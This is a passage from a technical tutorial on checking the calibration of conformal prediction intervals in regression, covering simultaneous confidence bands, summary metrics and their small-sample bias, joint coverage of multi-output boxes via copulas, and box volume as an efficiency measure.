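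However, this average does not depend on the data. In a random split, a test case is equally likely to have any rank among itself and the n calibration cases. If the model is fixed and no scores are tied, the expected coverage over random splits is therefore k/(n + 1) for any pool of scores. This holds even if January's errors are three times as large as July's, because shuffling mixes the months. To detect such a drift, the evaluator has to calibrate on earlier cases and test on later ones.

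When researchers refit the model for each split, the results also share data. Kuleshov and colleagues averaged over five random splits, each with a quarter of the data for testing. Two such test sets share a quarter of their cases on average, so one unusual group of cases can affect several of the five results. Cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests on each in turn, which removes the overlap between test sets but not between training sets. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases.

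If the other folds also serve as calibration data, a fold with large errors has low coverage when it is the test fold, but it widens the intervals for the other folds and raises their coverage. The fold results are therefore not independent, so dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds gives the wrong standard error.

### Why error bars at each level mislead

All points on a calibration curve come from the same test cases, and a hit at one level is also a hit at every higher level, so the points move together. For a perfectly calibrated fixed rule, the correlation between empirical coverage at level c and at a higher level d is

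√(c(1 − d) / (d(1 − c))).

The correlation between the observed coverages at two levels is 0.67 for the 80% and 90% levels, and 0.95 for 89% and 90%. Ten neighbouring points below the diagonal are therefore only slightly stronger evidence of overconfidence than one.

Error bars drawn separately at each level also give too many false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated and each of nine bars has a 5% chance of missing the diagonal, the chance that at least one misses it is between 5% and 37%. It would be 37% if the points were independent, but they are correlated.

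A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with a stated probability. For a fixed rule, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. If the rule is perfectly calibrated, then

P(largest gap from the diagonal > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40/(2m)), which is 4.3 percentage points for m = 1,000 test cases and 9.6 points for m = 200. An interval for a single level is narrower, at ±1.9 points for 90% coverage and 1,000 cases, so someone who only uses 90% intervals is better off testing that level alone.

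### A band that allows for the calibration set

The 4.3-point band is too narrow for split conformal prediction because it treats the thresholds as fixed. When the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, the share of calibration scores at or below it is k/n, and the share of test scores at or below it is the empirical coverage. The gap between the curve and the diagonal is therefore almost exactly the difference between the empirical distribution functions of the calibration and test scores. Comparing two such functions is an older problem in statistics, and its solution gives the correction.

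*Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) proves that the inequality above holds with m replaced by nm/(n + m) when two samples of equal size, with at least 458 cases each, come from the same distribution. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, this effective sample size is 500, and the band is ±6.1 points, plus at most a fifth of a point for rounding k. For unequal sizes, the paper confirms the inequality by computer over a limited range and conjectures that it holds more widely.

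Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, give a bound for any sizes, which needs only exchangeable scores without ties. With τ = nm/(n + m), the probability that the curve strays by more than λ on one side is at most

[1 + 2√(2π)·λτ/√(n + m)]·exp(−2τλ²).

*Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) then showed that, as both sets grow, the distribution of the largest gap multiplied by √τ approaches the Kolmogorov distribution, whose 95% point is 1.36. The table compares the resulting bands, in percentage points, with the guaranteed bound at 2.5% for each side. For the fixed rule, the guaranteed band is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band.

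| Intervals | Calibration cases | Test cases | Standard deviation at 90% | 95% band, large-sample | 95% band, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | none | 1,000 | 0.95 | ±4.3 | ±4.3 |
| Split conformal | 100 | 1,000 | 3.10 | ±14.2 | ±16.4 |
| Split conformal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.34 | ±6.1 | ±7.3 |
| Split conformal | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 | ±4.5 | ±5.2 |

The guaranteed bound is conservative, as Gazin's simulations also show. With 100 calibration cases, a curve 10 percentage points off the diagonal is compatible with a correct procedure. Using ten times as many test cases reduces the expected deviation much less than using ten times as many calibration cases.

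These bands assume that calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. If they don't, Gazin shows that the curve converges to a different line as the data grow, and weighting the calibration cases to resemble the test cases can correct this. Weighting reduces precision, however, because weighted cases behave like a smaller number of unweighted ones. According to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), that number is roughly the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 1,000 calibration cases have weight 3 and the rest have weight 1, they behave like 800 unweighted cases.

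### Bands that narrow towards the ends

A band of constant width is too wide at high levels. With 1,000 test cases, a fixed rule whose 99% intervals cover only 95% of outcomes misses five times as often as stated, yet it stays inside a band of ±4.3 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) makes the same objection to adding a constant margin to conformal p-values, because the margin is extremely conservative for the smallest ones.

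In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) instead build a band from the binomial distribution at each level. Their method simulates many test sets of m uniform random numbers and draws the curve for each. For each curve, it measures how extreme every point is under the binomial distribution at that point's level and records the most extreme value. It then sets the error rate at each level so that 95% of the simulated curves lie wholly inside the band. The band is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

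The same idea works for split conformal curves. Gazin and colleagues point out that the joint distribution of the conformal p-values depends only on n and m, so a computer can sample from it without real data. It repeatedly draws n + m random numbers and treats n of them as calibration scores and the other m as test scores.

Säilynoja and colleagues also recommend plotting the curve minus the diagonal, because for large test sets the band is so thin on ordinary axes that readers can't see whether the curve leaves it. They advise against relying on histograms, since the result can depend on the number of bins. In one sample of 250 values, a histogram with 20 bins stayed inside its error bars and one with 50 bins did not.

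### Four summary numbers

Papers that compare many models usually reduce each curve to one number. The signed mean gap is the average of empirical minus nominal coverage over all levels. It has a simple form, because a test case with critical level v is a hit at every level from v to 1, which is a share 1 − v of all levels. Coverage averaged over levels is therefore one minus the mean critical level, and the average nominal level is one half, so

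signed mean gap = ½ − mean critical level.

Critical levels lie between 0 and 1, so the signed mean gap is always between −50 and 50 points. Even a model whose intervals never contain the true value at any level scores only −50.

The main defect of the signed gap is that opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model's critical levels are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. Its 25% intervals contain none of the true values and its 75% intervals contain all of them, but the mean critical level is 50%, so the signed gap is zero. A similar pattern occurs when a model predicts the midpoint between two likely outcomes, because the truth is then never very close to the prediction or very far from it.

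The mean absolute gap ignores sign, so gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel. Averaged over all levels, it equals the area between the curve and the diagonal, which Nemani and colleagues call the miscalibration area. Kuleshov and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared gaps at chosen levels of the quantile curve, and set all weights to one in their experiments. The simultaneous bands control the largest gap.

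The table applies all four to the central-interval curve. The overconfident model, from the earlier worked example, understates its standard deviation by a factor of 1.5.

| Summary | Overconfident by 1.5 | Critical levels between 25% and 75% | Perfect calibration, 1,000 test cases (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean gap | −12.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | 12.6 points | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
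| Sum of squared gaps, levels 10% to 90% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.0017 |
| Largest gap | 19 points | 25 points | 2.7 points |

The mean absolute gap and the squared error are nearly the same for two models with quite different faults. Reporting the areas above and below the diagonal separately distinguishes the models. The overconfident model has 0 points above and 12.6 below, while the other has 6.25 on each side. The difference between the areas is the signed gap, and their sum is the absolute gap. *V-ECE* (2026) similarly splits the calibration error of classifiers into overconfident and underconfident parts.

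### The score of a perfect model

The last column of the table shows that, apart from the signed gap, no summary averages zero for a perfectly calibrated model. At level c the gap is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation √(c(1 − c)/m), and the average size of a Gaussian variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation. The average of √(c(1 − c)) over all levels is π/8, or 0.39. Multiplying gives

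expected mean absolute gap of a perfect model ≈ 0.31/√m.

The expected gap is 1.0 point for 1,000 test cases, 3.1 points for 100 and about 14 points for 5. The five test cases from the earlier example, with critical levels from 12% to 93%, have a mean absolute gap of 6.2 points, which is smaller than a perfect model would usually have. For split conformal intervals with n calibration cases and m test cases, 1/√m becomes √(1/n + 1/m), so 100 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases give an expected gap of 3.3 points.

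Nemani and colleagues report a mean absolute gap of 0.043 over eleven levels for a toy problem. If the levels run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, a perfectly calibrated model tested on about 40 cases would also score 0.043 on average. With 1,000 test cases, a gap of 0.043 would be clear evidence of miscalibration.

For a perfectly calibrated model tested on m cases, the expected sum of squared gaps at the nine levels from 10% to 90% is 1.65/m. Kuleshov and colleagues used datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases and held out a quarter of each for testing, so the expected sum is about 0.034 for the smallest dataset and 0.0008 for the largest. After recalibration, their Bayesian neural networks scored between 0.015 and 0.065. Scores in this range may be due to sampling noise alone on the smallest datasets, but they are too high for that on the largest, where some miscalibration remains.

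This bias distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. According to *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026), which concerns models that predict probabilities, the bias exaggerates miscalibration in small groups and can mislead judgments about fairness. A group of 100 people would have a mean absolute gap about three times that of a group of 1,000, even if the model were perfectly calibrated for both.

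The bias is easiest to correct in the squared error. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) at each level, where p̂ is the empirical coverage, removes the bias exactly for a fixed rule and m independent test cases. Evaluators can also simulate the scores a perfect model would get. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) did this with 10,000 simulated samples to test whether its networks' average error was larger than chance would explain.

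Bootstrapping the test set is less reliable. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, studied the analogous error for classifiers and found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when the model is nearly calibrated. Each resample keeps the noise of the original test set and adds more. The paper derives an interval that can include zero, so a developer can tell when a model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one.

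Using several summaries still requires care. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) found that metrics for regression often give conflicting results about whether the same recalibration helped, which lets a researcher report whichever one looks best. The paper also tested metrics on simulated predictions that were perfectly calibrated and then deliberately miscalibrated in four different ways. Among the scoring rules tested, the negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome) consistently detected the miscalibration, while others showed limited sensitivity.

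### Which levels deserve weight

An equally weighted average gives the most influence to the middle of the curve, where gaps have the most room to grow. In the overconfident example, the gap at the 80% level contributes more than six times as much to the squared error as the gap at 99%, although misses at 99% exceed their stated rate by a far larger factor. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation expected from chance reverses the order. With 1,000 test cases, the gap is 15 standard deviations at 80% and 24 at 99%.

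As an alternative to equal weights, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest weighting each level in proportion to the number of test cases at or below its quantile, to reduce the influence of levels with few data. On a quantile curve, this gives the 10% quantile about a ninth of the weight of the 90% quantile, even though chance variation is the same at both.

Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results, based on which intervals people will use. At very high levels, the size of the test set limits how well coverage can be checked. Calibrated 99.9% intervals would miss one of 1,000 test cases on average, but they would miss three or more about 8% of the time by chance. A test at that level needs tens of thousands of cases.

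### When overcoverage is a fault

A curve above the diagonal doesn't violate a guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage, and rounding makes slight overcoverage normal in split conformal prediction. A one-sided band is enough for someone who only needs protection against misses. With 1,000 test cases and a fixed rule, the curve would then have to fall 3.9 percentage points below the diagonal to count as evidence of a fault, instead of 4.3 with a two-sided band.

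Overcoverage is a fault when people use the level as a probability. If an insurer's 90% intervals cover 98% of yearly losses, losses outside the interval are a fifth as common as the insurer believes, and it may hold far too much money in reserve. Overcoverage may not matter at levels that nobody uses, such as the middle levels of the heavy-tailed example when people rely only on the 95% intervals.

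Summary numbers weight overcoverage and undercoverage equally, but at the 95% level coverage can be at most 5 points too high and as much as 95 points too low. A method that always outputs the whole real line has a gap of 5 points at that level, the same as a method with 90% coverage and intervals of reasonable length.

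## Joint coverage when a model predicts several quantities

Many regression models predict several quantities at once, such as tomorrow's temperature and wind speed, or the prices of 16 products. If each of the d outputs has its own interval, from lⱼ to uⱼ for output j, the intervals together form a box, or hyper-rectangle:

C(x) = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [l_d, u_d].

The box contains the true values only if every one of them lies in its own interval. Suppose a forecast gives 14.7 to 19.3 °C for the temperature and 8 to 20 km/h for the wind. If the actual values are 18.0 °C and 23 km/h, the temperature is inside its interval but the wind is not, so the box counts as a miss.

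Per-output coverage is the coverage of one output's intervals on their own. Joint coverage is the probability that all outputs lie in their intervals at the same time, and evaluators estimate it as

joint empirical coverage = (number of test cases with every output inside its interval) / m.

A joint calibration curve plots this share against the nominal joint level. Each test case is still a single hit or miss, so for a fixed rule the sampling errors and bands are the same as for one output. A case with one value slightly outside its interval counts as a miss, just like a case with all 16 far outside, so some methods control a looser error rate that allows a fraction of the outputs to miss.

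### From per-output coverage to joint coverage

Joint coverage depends on whether the intervals for different outputs miss on the same cases. Suppose the intervals for each output have 90% coverage. If the errors are independent, joint coverage for d outputs is 0.9 to the power d, which is 81% for two outputs and about 19% for 16. If the errors are perfectly dependent, all the intervals miss on the same 10% of cases, and joint coverage stays at 90%. Joint coverage is lowest when the misses overlap as little as possible.

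| Outputs | Least possible overlap | Independent errors | Perfectly dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 20% | 43% | 90% |
| 16 | 0% | 19% | 90% |

With 16 outputs, the average case has 1.6 misses in all three columns, so per-output coverage cannot distinguish between them.

### Per-output levels for a joint target

To reach a joint level of 1 − α, the per-output intervals have to be wider. The Bonferroni correction gives each output the significance level α/d. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the d separate miss probabilities, so it is at most d × α/d = α. This bound holds for any dependence between the outputs. Split conformal intervals have guaranteed finite-sample coverage for each output, so applying the correction to them gives a finite-sample guarantee for the box.

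If the errors are independent, a common per-output level αₜ has to satisfy (1 − αₜ)^d = 1 − α, so

αₜ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/d).

If they are perfectly dependent, no correction is needed and αₜ = α. For 90% joint coverage of 16 outputs, the three assumptions give these levels:

| Assumption | Per-output significance level | Per-output coverage | Calibration cases needed for finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
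| None (Bonferroni) | 0.625% | 99.375% | 159 |
| Independent errors | 0.656% | 99.344% | 152 |
| Perfectly dependent errors | 10% | 90% | 9 |

The last column comes from applying the rule n ≥ 1/α − 1 to each output. With 150 calibration cases, the two stricter corrections give infinite intervals.

The independence correction does not guarantee joint coverage in general. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that dependent errors can push the joint error rate above its target. The possible shortfall in coverage is small at high target levels. With 16 outputs and a 90% target, the worst possible dependence lowers joint coverage only to 89.5%, because the independence level is so close to the Bonferroni level. At a 50% target, the worst case is 32%. The harmful kind of dependence is negative, where a large error on one output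 makes large errors on the others less likely. *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (Sampson and Chan, 2024) cites a 1967 result by Šidák that joint coverage is never below the product of the per-output coverages when errors are Gaussian.

### Copulas

Between independence and perfect dependence, a user needs a function that converts per-output levels into a joint level. A copula is such a function. Let Vⱼ be the critical level of output j for a random test case, which is uniform between 0 and 1 if that output's intervals are calibrated. The copula is the joint distribution function of these levels:

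C(u₁, …, u_d) = P(V₁ ≤ u₁, …, V_d ≤ u_d).

If output j has an interval at level uⱼ, the right-hand side is the probability that all the intervals contain their true values, so C gives the joint coverage. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be split into the distributions of its separate variables and a copula, which is unique if those distributions are continuous. A user can therefore estimate how the errors depend on each other separately from how large they are.

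C is the product of the levels if the errors are independent and the smallest level if they are perfectly dependent. No copula can exceed the smallest level. To get a box with joint level 1 − α and the same level u for every output, the user solves C(u, …, u) = 1 − α for u.

The Gumbel copula has one parameter, θ ≥ 1, which runs from independence at θ = 1 towards perfect dependence as θ grows. When all levels equal u, it reduces to

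C(u, …, u) = u^k, where k = d^(1/θ),

so the d outputs behave like k independent ones. With 16 outputs and θ = 2, k is 4, and the per-output significance level for 90% joint coverage is 2.6%.

The empirical copula estimates joint coverage at given levels without assuming a formula. The estimate is the share of calibration cases whose errors all fall below the corresponding thresholds. Suppose the nine calibration days also have wind errors, ranked from 1 (smallest) to 9.

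| Rank of temperature error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of wind error on the same day | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Larger of the two | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

If the threshold for each output is its seventh smallest error, both errors are within their thresholds on six of the nine days, so the estimated joint coverage is 67%. It would be (7/9)², or 60%, if the two errors were independent, and 78% if they were perfectly dependent.

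### Joint calibration curves on eight datasets

In 2021, Messoudi and colleagues compared the independent, Gumbel and empirical copulas using a joint calibration curve and the median volume of the boxes, a pattern that later work followed. Their eight public datasets have 2 to 16 outputs and 1,059 to 241,600 cases. The datasets include river flows at eight sites (rf1 and rf2) and the prices of 16 products one day and 20 days ahead (scm1d and scm20d).

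They used ten-fold cross-validation, with a tenth of each fold's training examples set aside for calibration. In each fold they followed the same steps.

1. Train a neural network that predicts all outputs together, on data scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Train a second network to predict the error sizes of all outputs, and compute normalised scores (with β = 0.1).
3. Estimate the copula from the scores of the calibration cases. The independent copula needs no estimate.
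4. For each joint level, solve for the common per-output level, read each output's threshold from its calibration scores, build the boxes for the test cases and count the joint hits.

They gave every output the same level because they had no reason to treat any output more cautiously than another. As far as they knew, no one had settled how a user should choose unequal levels.

They summarised each curve by its signed mean gap, which the table gives in percentage points for six datasets. The table leaves out music origin and sgemm because the preprint's entries for them conflict with its own plots and text, and appear to be misprints. The last column shows the gap the independent copula would have if the errors were perfectly dependent. Joint coverage at level c would then be c^(1/d), which averages d/(d + 1) over all levels.

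| Dataset | Outputs | Independent | Gumbel | Empirical | Independent copula under perfect dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indoor loc | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| scpf | 3 | 9.0 | 2.7 | −1.4 | 25.0 |
| rf1 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | −0.01 | 38.9 |
| rf2 | 8 | 6.1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 38.9 |
| scm1d | 16 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −0.7 | 44.1 |
| scm20d | 16 | 16.8 | 10.2 | −1.3 | 44.1 |

The independent copula's curve was above the identity line on all six datasets. Conformal calibration keeps each output's coverage close to its nominal level, so the excess must come from misses that fall on the same cases more often than independence predicts. The gap between the curve and the line therefore measures dependence between the errors. The maximum possible gap grows with the number of outputs, so gaps are not directly comparable across datasets. The gap is 9.0 points on scpf and 14.4 points on scm1d, but it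 is 36% of the maximum on scpf and 33% on scm1d.

The curve shows dependence between the normalised errors, not between the outputs themselves. Two strongly correlated outputs can have independent errors if the model captures what they share. Errors can also be dependent in size without being correlated in sign, for example when storms make both temperature and wind hard to forecast. Dividing each error by its predicted size removes some of this dependence. Intervals that are too wide for each output also raise the curve, so an evaluator should check the per-output curves before attributing a high curve to dependence.

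The Gumbel copula removed less than half of the gap on scm1d and scm20d. It assumes that every pair of outputs is equally dependent, and the 16 outputs in each dataset form 120 pairs.

The empirical copula's gaps are small enough to be mostly due to chance. For a correct procedure with n calibration cases and m test cases, the signed mean gap has a standard deviation of roughly 0.29·√(1/n + 1/m). This gives 1.4 points per fold on rf1 and 3.9 on scpf, close to the measured variation of 1.5 and 4.2 points. Still, the average gap was negative on five of the six datasets. Messoudi and colleagues attributed the slight undercoverage on scpf to its small size, and suggested the Gumbel copula for users who prefer too much coverage to too little.

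### Why the empirical copula undercovers with little data

The empirical copula uses the same calibration cases to set the thresholds and to count how many cases fall within them. Suppose there are 30 calibration cases and 16 outputs with independent errors. The widest box uses the largest calibration error for every output, so it contains all 30 calibration cases by construction. A new case's error on one output is below the largest of the 30 calibration errors with probability 30/31, so the new case falls inside the box on all 16 outputs with probability (30/31)¹⁶, or 59%. Since this is the widest box, no choice of level can give 90% joint coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases, the same calculation gives 98%.

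Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2022), in *Ellipsoidal conformal inference for Multi-Target Regression*, tested the empirical copula on 19 datasets at a 90% target, with plain and normalised scores. Coverage was 90.0% on sgemm, about 89% on music origin and 88% to 90% on scm1d and scm20d. It fell to 63% to 69% on oes97 and 67% to 72% on atp1d, which have only a few hundred cases each.

In *Semiparametric Conformal Prediction*, Park, Tibshirani and Cho (2024) reported larger shortfalls. At a 90% target, the empirical copula covered 42% of cases on rf1 with 225 calibration cases and 75% on scm1d with 448, while the independent copula covered 96% on both. The small calibration set cannot explain the 42% on rf1, because expected coverage with 225 cases is still about 87% for eight independent outputs with equal levels. The implementations probably differ, perhaps in how they search for per-output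 levels.

Park and colleagues' own method uses a vine copula, which builds the joint distribution from a sequence of two-variable copulas, so the dependence can differ between pairs of outputs. Its coverage was 91% on rf1 and 91% to 92% on scm1d.

### Which methods guarantee joint coverage

Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, explain why copula methods lack a finite-sample guarantee. These methods do not assign each case a single score fixed in advance, so the rank argument of split conformal prediction does not apply. The empirical copula is valid only as the calibration set grows without limit. A parametric copula such as the Gumbel also has to match the true dependence. The vine copula's guarantee is asymptotic too. Park and colleagues also prove that its coverage is at least 1 − α minus the distance between the true and estimated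 score distributions, but that distance is unknown in practice.

Methods that reduce each case to one number can use the rank argument directly. The simplest uses the largest absolute error across the outputs as the score. The threshold q for that score gives a box whose interval for each output j is ŷⱼ ± q. A 90% joint box then needs only nine calibration cases, regardless of the number of outputs. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (Fan and Sesia, 2025) rescales the errors before taking the largest, as do Sampson and Chan.

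| Method | Guarantee of joint coverage | What sets the relative widths |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Finite-sample | Each output's own errors |
| Largest raw error | Finite-sample | Nothing: all widths are equal |
| Sampson and Chan | Finite-sample | Initial intervals from separate data |
| Fan and Sesia | Finite-sample | Mean and standard deviation of each output's errors |
| Rousseau and Messoudi, outer box | Finite-sample | A percentile of each output's errors |
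| Independent copula | Only if the errors are independent | Each output's own errors |
| Gumbel copula | Asymptotic, if the errors follow it | Each output's own errors |
| Empirical copula | Asymptotic | Each output's own errors |
| Vine copula | Asymptotic | Each output's own errors |

Copula methods can also gain a finite-sample guarantee with an extra step. According to *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction*, Sun and Yu's 2024 method does this by combining the empirical copula with conformal estimates of each output's error distribution. *Hierarchical Copula-based Conformal Prediction and Exact Validity via Nested Prediction Regions* (Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates copula boxes that are always nested. Because the boxes are nested, each held-out case has a joint critical level, which can serve as an ordinary conformal score.

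### Balance

A box is balanced if all its intervals have the same per-output coverage. Joint coverage alone can't show whether a box is balanced, because many combinations of per-output coverage give the same joint coverage. With three independent outputs, three 96.5% intervals give 90% joint coverage, and so do one 90% interval and two that span the whole real line. Sampson and Chan use a similar extreme case to show that a box can be valid but practically useless.

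Using the largest raw error as the score produces a milder form of this fault. The output with the largest errors determines the threshold, so the other outputs get intervals of the same width, which is wider than they need. Sampson and Chan simulated three outputs with correlated errors of different sizes, at a 90% joint target. The table compares this score with the quantile-regression version of their method.

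| | Largest raw error: coverage | Length | Sampson and Chan: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 99.2% | 49.5 | 94.6% | 24.1 |
| Output 2 | 99.7% | 49.5 | 93.4% | 20.9 |
| Output 3 | 90.4% | 49.5 | 95.1% | 43.8 |
| Joint | 90.0% | | 90.0% | |

For a model that predicts single values, the method divides the calibration data in two. It uses one part to set an initial interval for each output. For each case in the other part, it measures how far each true value lies outside its interval (negative if inside), divides that distance by the interval's length and keeps the largest result as the score. It then extends both ends of every interval by the same fraction of the interval's length, set by the conformal threshold. For example, if the initial intervals are ±2 °C for temperature and ±6 km/h for wind, a threshold of 0.25 adds 1 °C to each end of the temperature interval and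 3 km/h to each end of the wind interval, giving ±3 °C and ±9 km/h. The quantile version takes its initial intervals from the trained model, so it needs only one calibration set.

Joint coverage has the same finite-sample bounds as split conformal coverage for one output, with n counting only the cases used for the threshold. Balance across outputs holds only asymptotically, and it requires a model that becomes accurate as the data grow and errors that have the same distribution for every output apart from their scale. In a simulation that met the scale condition, with ten outputs and error correlations of 0.9, every output had 96.5% coverage and joint coverage was 90.0%. Three independent outputs with 96.5% coverage each would have about the same joint coverage, since 0.965³ is about 0.9. Bonferroni intervals covered 99% per output and 96.3% jointly. In another simulation, where the spread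 of some errors varied with the inputs, per-output coverage ranged from 98.1% to 99.5%.

The choice of method matters less with two outputs. Sampson and Chan predicted the systolic and diastolic blood pressure of 1,289 children, using 200 calibration cases and averaging the results over 200 random splits. Their boxes contained both values 89.9% of the time, with coverage of 94.1% and 93.5% for the individual outputs. Conformal intervals with the Bonferroni correction had 91.5% joint coverage. Without conformal calibration, intervals from neural networks trained for 95% coverage per output had only 85.9% joint coverage.

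Evaluators can check balance by plotting each output's coverage against the joint nominal level. If the box is balanced, the curves coincide, apart from sampling error. They normally lie above the diagonal, because an output's coverage can't be lower than the joint coverage. Sampson and Chan argue that balance is fair, since a miss on one output is usually as serious as a miss on another. When one output matters more, such as when a dam operator cares mainly about one river gauge, unequal coverage may be better.

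### Standardising errors without a second calibration set

Splitting the calibration data makes the threshold less precise, which matters most when data are scarce. Fan and Sesia avoid the split by standardising each output's errors. If eⱼ is the absolute error on output j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of such errors, the score is

score = maxⱼ (eⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ, which leads to the interval ŷⱼ ± (μⱼ + q·σⱼ).

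The nine temperature errors have a mean of 1.3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. If the wind errors have a mean of 4 km/h and a standard deviation of 3 km/h, and q is 1.5, the intervals are ±2.7 °C and ±8.5 km/h. The noisier output gets the wider interval without affecting the width of the other.

Estimating μⱼ and σⱼ from the calibration cases breaks the guarantee, because those cases influence the scale of their own scores and the new case does not. Fan and Sesia therefore start from an ideal procedure that includes the new case's unknown error in the mean and standard deviation. All n + 1 cases are then treated alike, and the rank argument holds. They rewrite the resulting condition in terms of the n known errors, which turns the half-length of the interval into

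μⱼ + q·σⱼ·√((n + 1)² / (n² − (n + 1)q²)),

with μⱼ and σⱼ now computed from the calibration cases alone. For q = 1.5, the square root is 1.31 with nine calibration cases and 1.02 with 100, so this correction soon becomes negligible.

The threshold q also depends on the unknown error. Taking the worst case over every possible error gives valid boxes, but they are much too wide. Fan and Sesia divide the possible errors into cells, using the sorted calibration errors as boundaries, and find the worst case within each cell. They enclose all the values that remain possible in one box. With d outputs there are (n + 1)^d cells, but a shortcut reduces the search to n + 1 candidates per output. If the residuals are absolute errors, the half-lengths are the same for every new input, so the user computes them only once. The guarantee assumes exchangeable data, errors without ties and a finite variance.

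In simulations with ten outputs, whose noise had standard deviations from 1 to 10, the method's joint coverage stayed at or slightly above 90% for calibration sets of 30 to 500 cases. The empirical copula's coverage was too low in small samples. The method's coverage also stayed near its target in tests with infinite-variance noise, to which the theory does not apply.

Rousseau and Messoudi replace the mean and standard deviation with a percentile, which depends only on the order of the errors and is less sensitive to outliers. Their score is the largest ratio of an error to its output's percentile. The percentile again includes the unknown error, but adding one value to the sorted calibration errors can move the percentile only between two neighbouring errors. The exact region is not a box. They prove that a slightly larger outer box has joint coverage of at least 1 − α, while a smaller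 inner box has no such guarantee. Joint coverage was valid in their experiments on 29 real datasets.

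## Hyper-rectangle volume as a measure of efficiency

Joint coverage doesn't show how large a box is. Evaluators measure that by its volume, the product of the interval lengths:

volume = (u₁ − l₁) × (u₂ − l₂) × … × (u_d − l_d).

With two outputs, the volume is an area. The forecast of 14.7 to 19.3 °C and 8 to 20 km/h gives a box of 4.6 × 12 = 55.2 °C·km/h. Suppose another method has the same joint coverage and the same temperature interval, but its wind interval is only 9 km/h long, so its area is 41.4 °C·km/h. Someone planning for every combination of temperature and wind inside the box then has a quarter fewer to prepare for, at the same risk of a miss. The comparison is only fair at equal joint coverage, because any method can shrink its boxes by missing more often.

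### Units and standardisation

Measuring the wind in m/s instead of km/h divides every area by 3.6 but doesn't change the ratio between two methods' areas, so "25% smaller" means the same thing in any units. A volume on its own means little, and volumes from different datasets can't sensibly be averaged.

Researchers often standardise the outputs first by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that a length of 1 means one standard deviation. As a rough guide, a 90% interval for a Gaussian output is 3.29 standard deviations long if the model ignores the inputs, so a model whose 90% intervals are nearly that long has learned very little from the inputs.

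Standardisation can also change the boxes themselves if the method compares raw errors across outputs. Rousseau and Messoudi evidently kept the original units, since some of their volumes exceed 10⁵⁰. On a house-price dataset with two outputs, the largest-raw-error score gave both outputs intervals about 385,000 units long, for an area of 10^11.17. The other methods' areas were near 10^5.2, or about 166,000, so an interval less than one unit long was enough for the second output. Standardising the outputs would remove most of this nearly millionfold difference, which comes from the units.

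### Averages, infinite sides and zero sides

Some methods give every input a box of the same volume, which Sampson and Chan list as a drawback of the version of their method that starts from single-value predictions. When volumes vary, the choice of average matters. If five test cases have volumes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1,000, the mean is 203, the median is 4 and the geometric mean (the exponential of the average log volume) is 9.1.

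Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, report the median as well as the mean, so that a few very large regions don't dominate the result. But the median can hide a serious fault, because it stays finite even if 40% of the boxes are infinite. A single infinite box makes both the mean and the geometric mean infinite.

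Conversely, if one side has zero length, the volume is zero however long the other sides are, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Zero-length sides occur when a model predicts an output exactly in most calibration cases, for example when the output is nearly always zero. Evaluators should therefore report the share of infinite and zero-length intervals separately.

With many outputs, volumes can also be too small for a computer to store. Dheur and colleagues applied their methods to colour images with 3,072 outputs, each between 0 and 1. A box with sides of 0.5 would have a volume of about 10⁻⁹²⁵, but the smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 10⁻³²⁴. The mean volume was computed as zero, so they reported the logarithm of the geometric mean instead. For boxes, adding the logarithms of the side lengths instead of multiplying the lengths avoids the problem.

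### Compounding across outputs

Small differences in side length compound as the number of outputs d grows. If every side of a box is 10% longer, its volume is 1.1^d times as large, or about 4.6 times for 16 outputs.

| Outputs | Volume ratio when all sides are 10% longer | Side ratio when the volume is 10 times as large |
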